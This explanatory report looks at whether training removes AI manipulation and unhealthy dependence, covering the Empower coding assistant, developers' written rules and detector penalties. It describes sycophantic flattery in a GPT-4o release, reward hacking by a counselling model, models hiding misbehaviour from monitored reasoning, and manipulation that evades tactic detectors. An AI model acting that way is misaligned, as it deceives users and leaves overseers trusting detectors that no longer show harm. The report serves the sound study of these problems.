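H is the uncertainty about what she will write next, and π is the probability that a language model assigns to what she actually wrote. If the model can easily predict her next words, writing them herself gives her little control over the program, so the assistant may as well write them.

A method called Empower takes an existing program, cuts it off at a random point, and finds the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. It trains a coding assistant to write that much and then stop. Ideally, the assistant fills in the routine code and hands control back when the programmer has a real decision to make.

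In simulations where one language model played the assistant and another played the programmer, Empower raised the programmer's success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same programs. The model that played the programmer had also written those programs, which may have made its next words easier to predict. But Empower also achieved higher success rates than the baselines when a different model played the programmer.

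The researchers also ran a study with 18 people, comparing Empower with an untrained assistant limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. Empower also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333.

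These results show that people liked an assistant that stopped at the right point, but not that it made them more capable. Participants worked on the problem alone before they used the assistants but not afterwards, so the study couldn't detect whether they had learned anything or become dependent on the help. A beginner may need to write routine code many times before she understands it, and an assistant that always writes it for her could score well by this measure while holding her back.

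With this method, unlike the other signals, the assistant can't raise its score by influencing a live user, because the scores come from text that people (or models standing in for them) wrote before training began. That protection would weaken if a company kept collecting new text from people who had already worked with the assistant, because the assistant would have partly shaped their habits.

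Outside programming, predictability is a worse guide to what people want done for them. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could automatically take actions they can predict the user would take. If a user opens a betting app every evening at nine, such an agent could open it for them. A compulsive habit is easy to predict because the person has so little control over it, and an assistant that acted on the prediction would disempower them.

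A more direct signal would be how well users do on their own later, for example in a test a week after a lesson. This would take much longer to collect, and a tutor could still raise its score by coaching students for the test, but it would at least reward a lasting change in what users can do without help.

### Developers' written rules

Large AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These can cover distinctions that are hard to express as a formula, such as the one between healthy and unhealthy reliance.

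Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude, the company's chatbot, to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It says that Claude should avoid flattering people and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance if this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her programming should get a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

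This standard handles teaching better than any of the formulas because it depends on what the person is trying to achieve. But it has the same weakness as Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement: someone a system has made dependent may endorse the dependence. A model could also satisfy the rule on emotional support superficially, by ending every conversation with a kind remark about calling a friend while otherwise behaving in ways that make the friend seem unnecessary.

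Anthropic sees a related danger in training strict rules and generally prefers to train judgement. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help might learn, more generally, to put protecting itself from blame ahead of the person's needs. Anthropic offers this as its current understanding and doesn't describe an experiment. If that understanding is right, a narrow penalty on a particular manipulative phrase could also teach a model more than its designers intended.

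OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* calls a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major update and emphasised customisability and intellectual freedom, within limits meant to prevent real harm. The two companies' concerns can conflict. For example, a user may freely choose a chatbot that praises everything he does, but respecting that choice may not be good for him in the long run.

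Anthropic's published rules for Claude are evidence of what the company intends, and there is some evidence that it also trains on them. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. This does not show that the training works. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document, and says it will be open about this in places such as its system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models.

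A good result in a system card would show only how the finished model behaved on the company's tests. To find out whether a rule about dependence affected that behaviour, the company would have to train one version of the model with the rule and one without, then compare their effects on users. In February 2025, OpenAI said it was sharing early results on how well its models followed the Model Spec. Two months later it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and its release process had no test for sycophancy.

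Some evidence also comes from real use. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues judged to have more disempowerment potential. So if a company trains on both users' ratings and its own written rules, the ratings may work against the rules.

### Whether penalties remove manipulation or hide it

A penalty can act only on the manipulation that a detector finds. Training might make the model less manipulative or make its manipulation harder to detect, and the penalty would fall in either case.

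Abdulhai and colleagues provide the clearest example of a large fall in deception, but they measured it with the same score they had used as the training reward. The score would fall if the model became more honest, but also if it began misleading people about things the score didn't cover. The results of Baldo and colleagues are more convincing in this respect, because ratings improved even though the benchmark and two of its judges were not used in training. However, the improvement was mostly in the quality and style of counselling.

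The same researchers also tested whether fixing known faults is enough. They used the habits found during training to build about 15,000 new examples, then retrained the reward model to prefer replies without those habits. When they trained a counsellor on the new reward model without any penalties, its MindEval rating again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The habits were mostly different this time, much as the booking chatbot had switched tactics.

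In both cases the model learned a different way to score well. The researchers could still see the new behaviour once they looked, so it wasn't quite hidden. But a company that kept using its old detector would have seen the number of problems fall and might have concluded that it had solved them.

Developers could try to detect hidden manipulation by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose work Baldo and colleagues cite, have warned that training against misbehaviour in this reasoning can lead models to hide the misbehaviour from it. Their warning is about misbehaviour in general, not manipulation of users specifically.

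Penalising only a model's answers may not avoid this problem. Baldo and colleagues found that habits rewarded in a model's answers also spread to its reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Penalising those habits in the answers suppressed them in the reasoning too. If manipulation behaves like these habits, penalising manipulative answers could also remove signs of manipulation from the reasoning, even if the model still influenced people in other ways.

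A penalty could also remove the tactics it targets without reducing the model's influence. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, the model told to manipulate used detectable tactics far more often than the model given only a goal, yet the two changed people's minds at about the same rate. A penalty that brought the first model's use of tactics down to the second's would look very successful to a developer who tracked only tactics, even if the model still changed as many minds as before.

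A better test would measure both how often the detector flags replies and how often users make bad choices. Researchers could randomly assign people to the chatbot from before or after the penalty was applied, give each version an incentive to steer them towards a bad choice, and count how many make it. Suppose the share of flagged replies falls from 30% to 3%. If the share of people who choose badly also falls, from 40% to 15%, the penalty has probably reduced harmful influence. If it falls only to 39%, the model is influencing people in another way that the detector misses, so developers can no longer rely on the detector to warn them of the harm.
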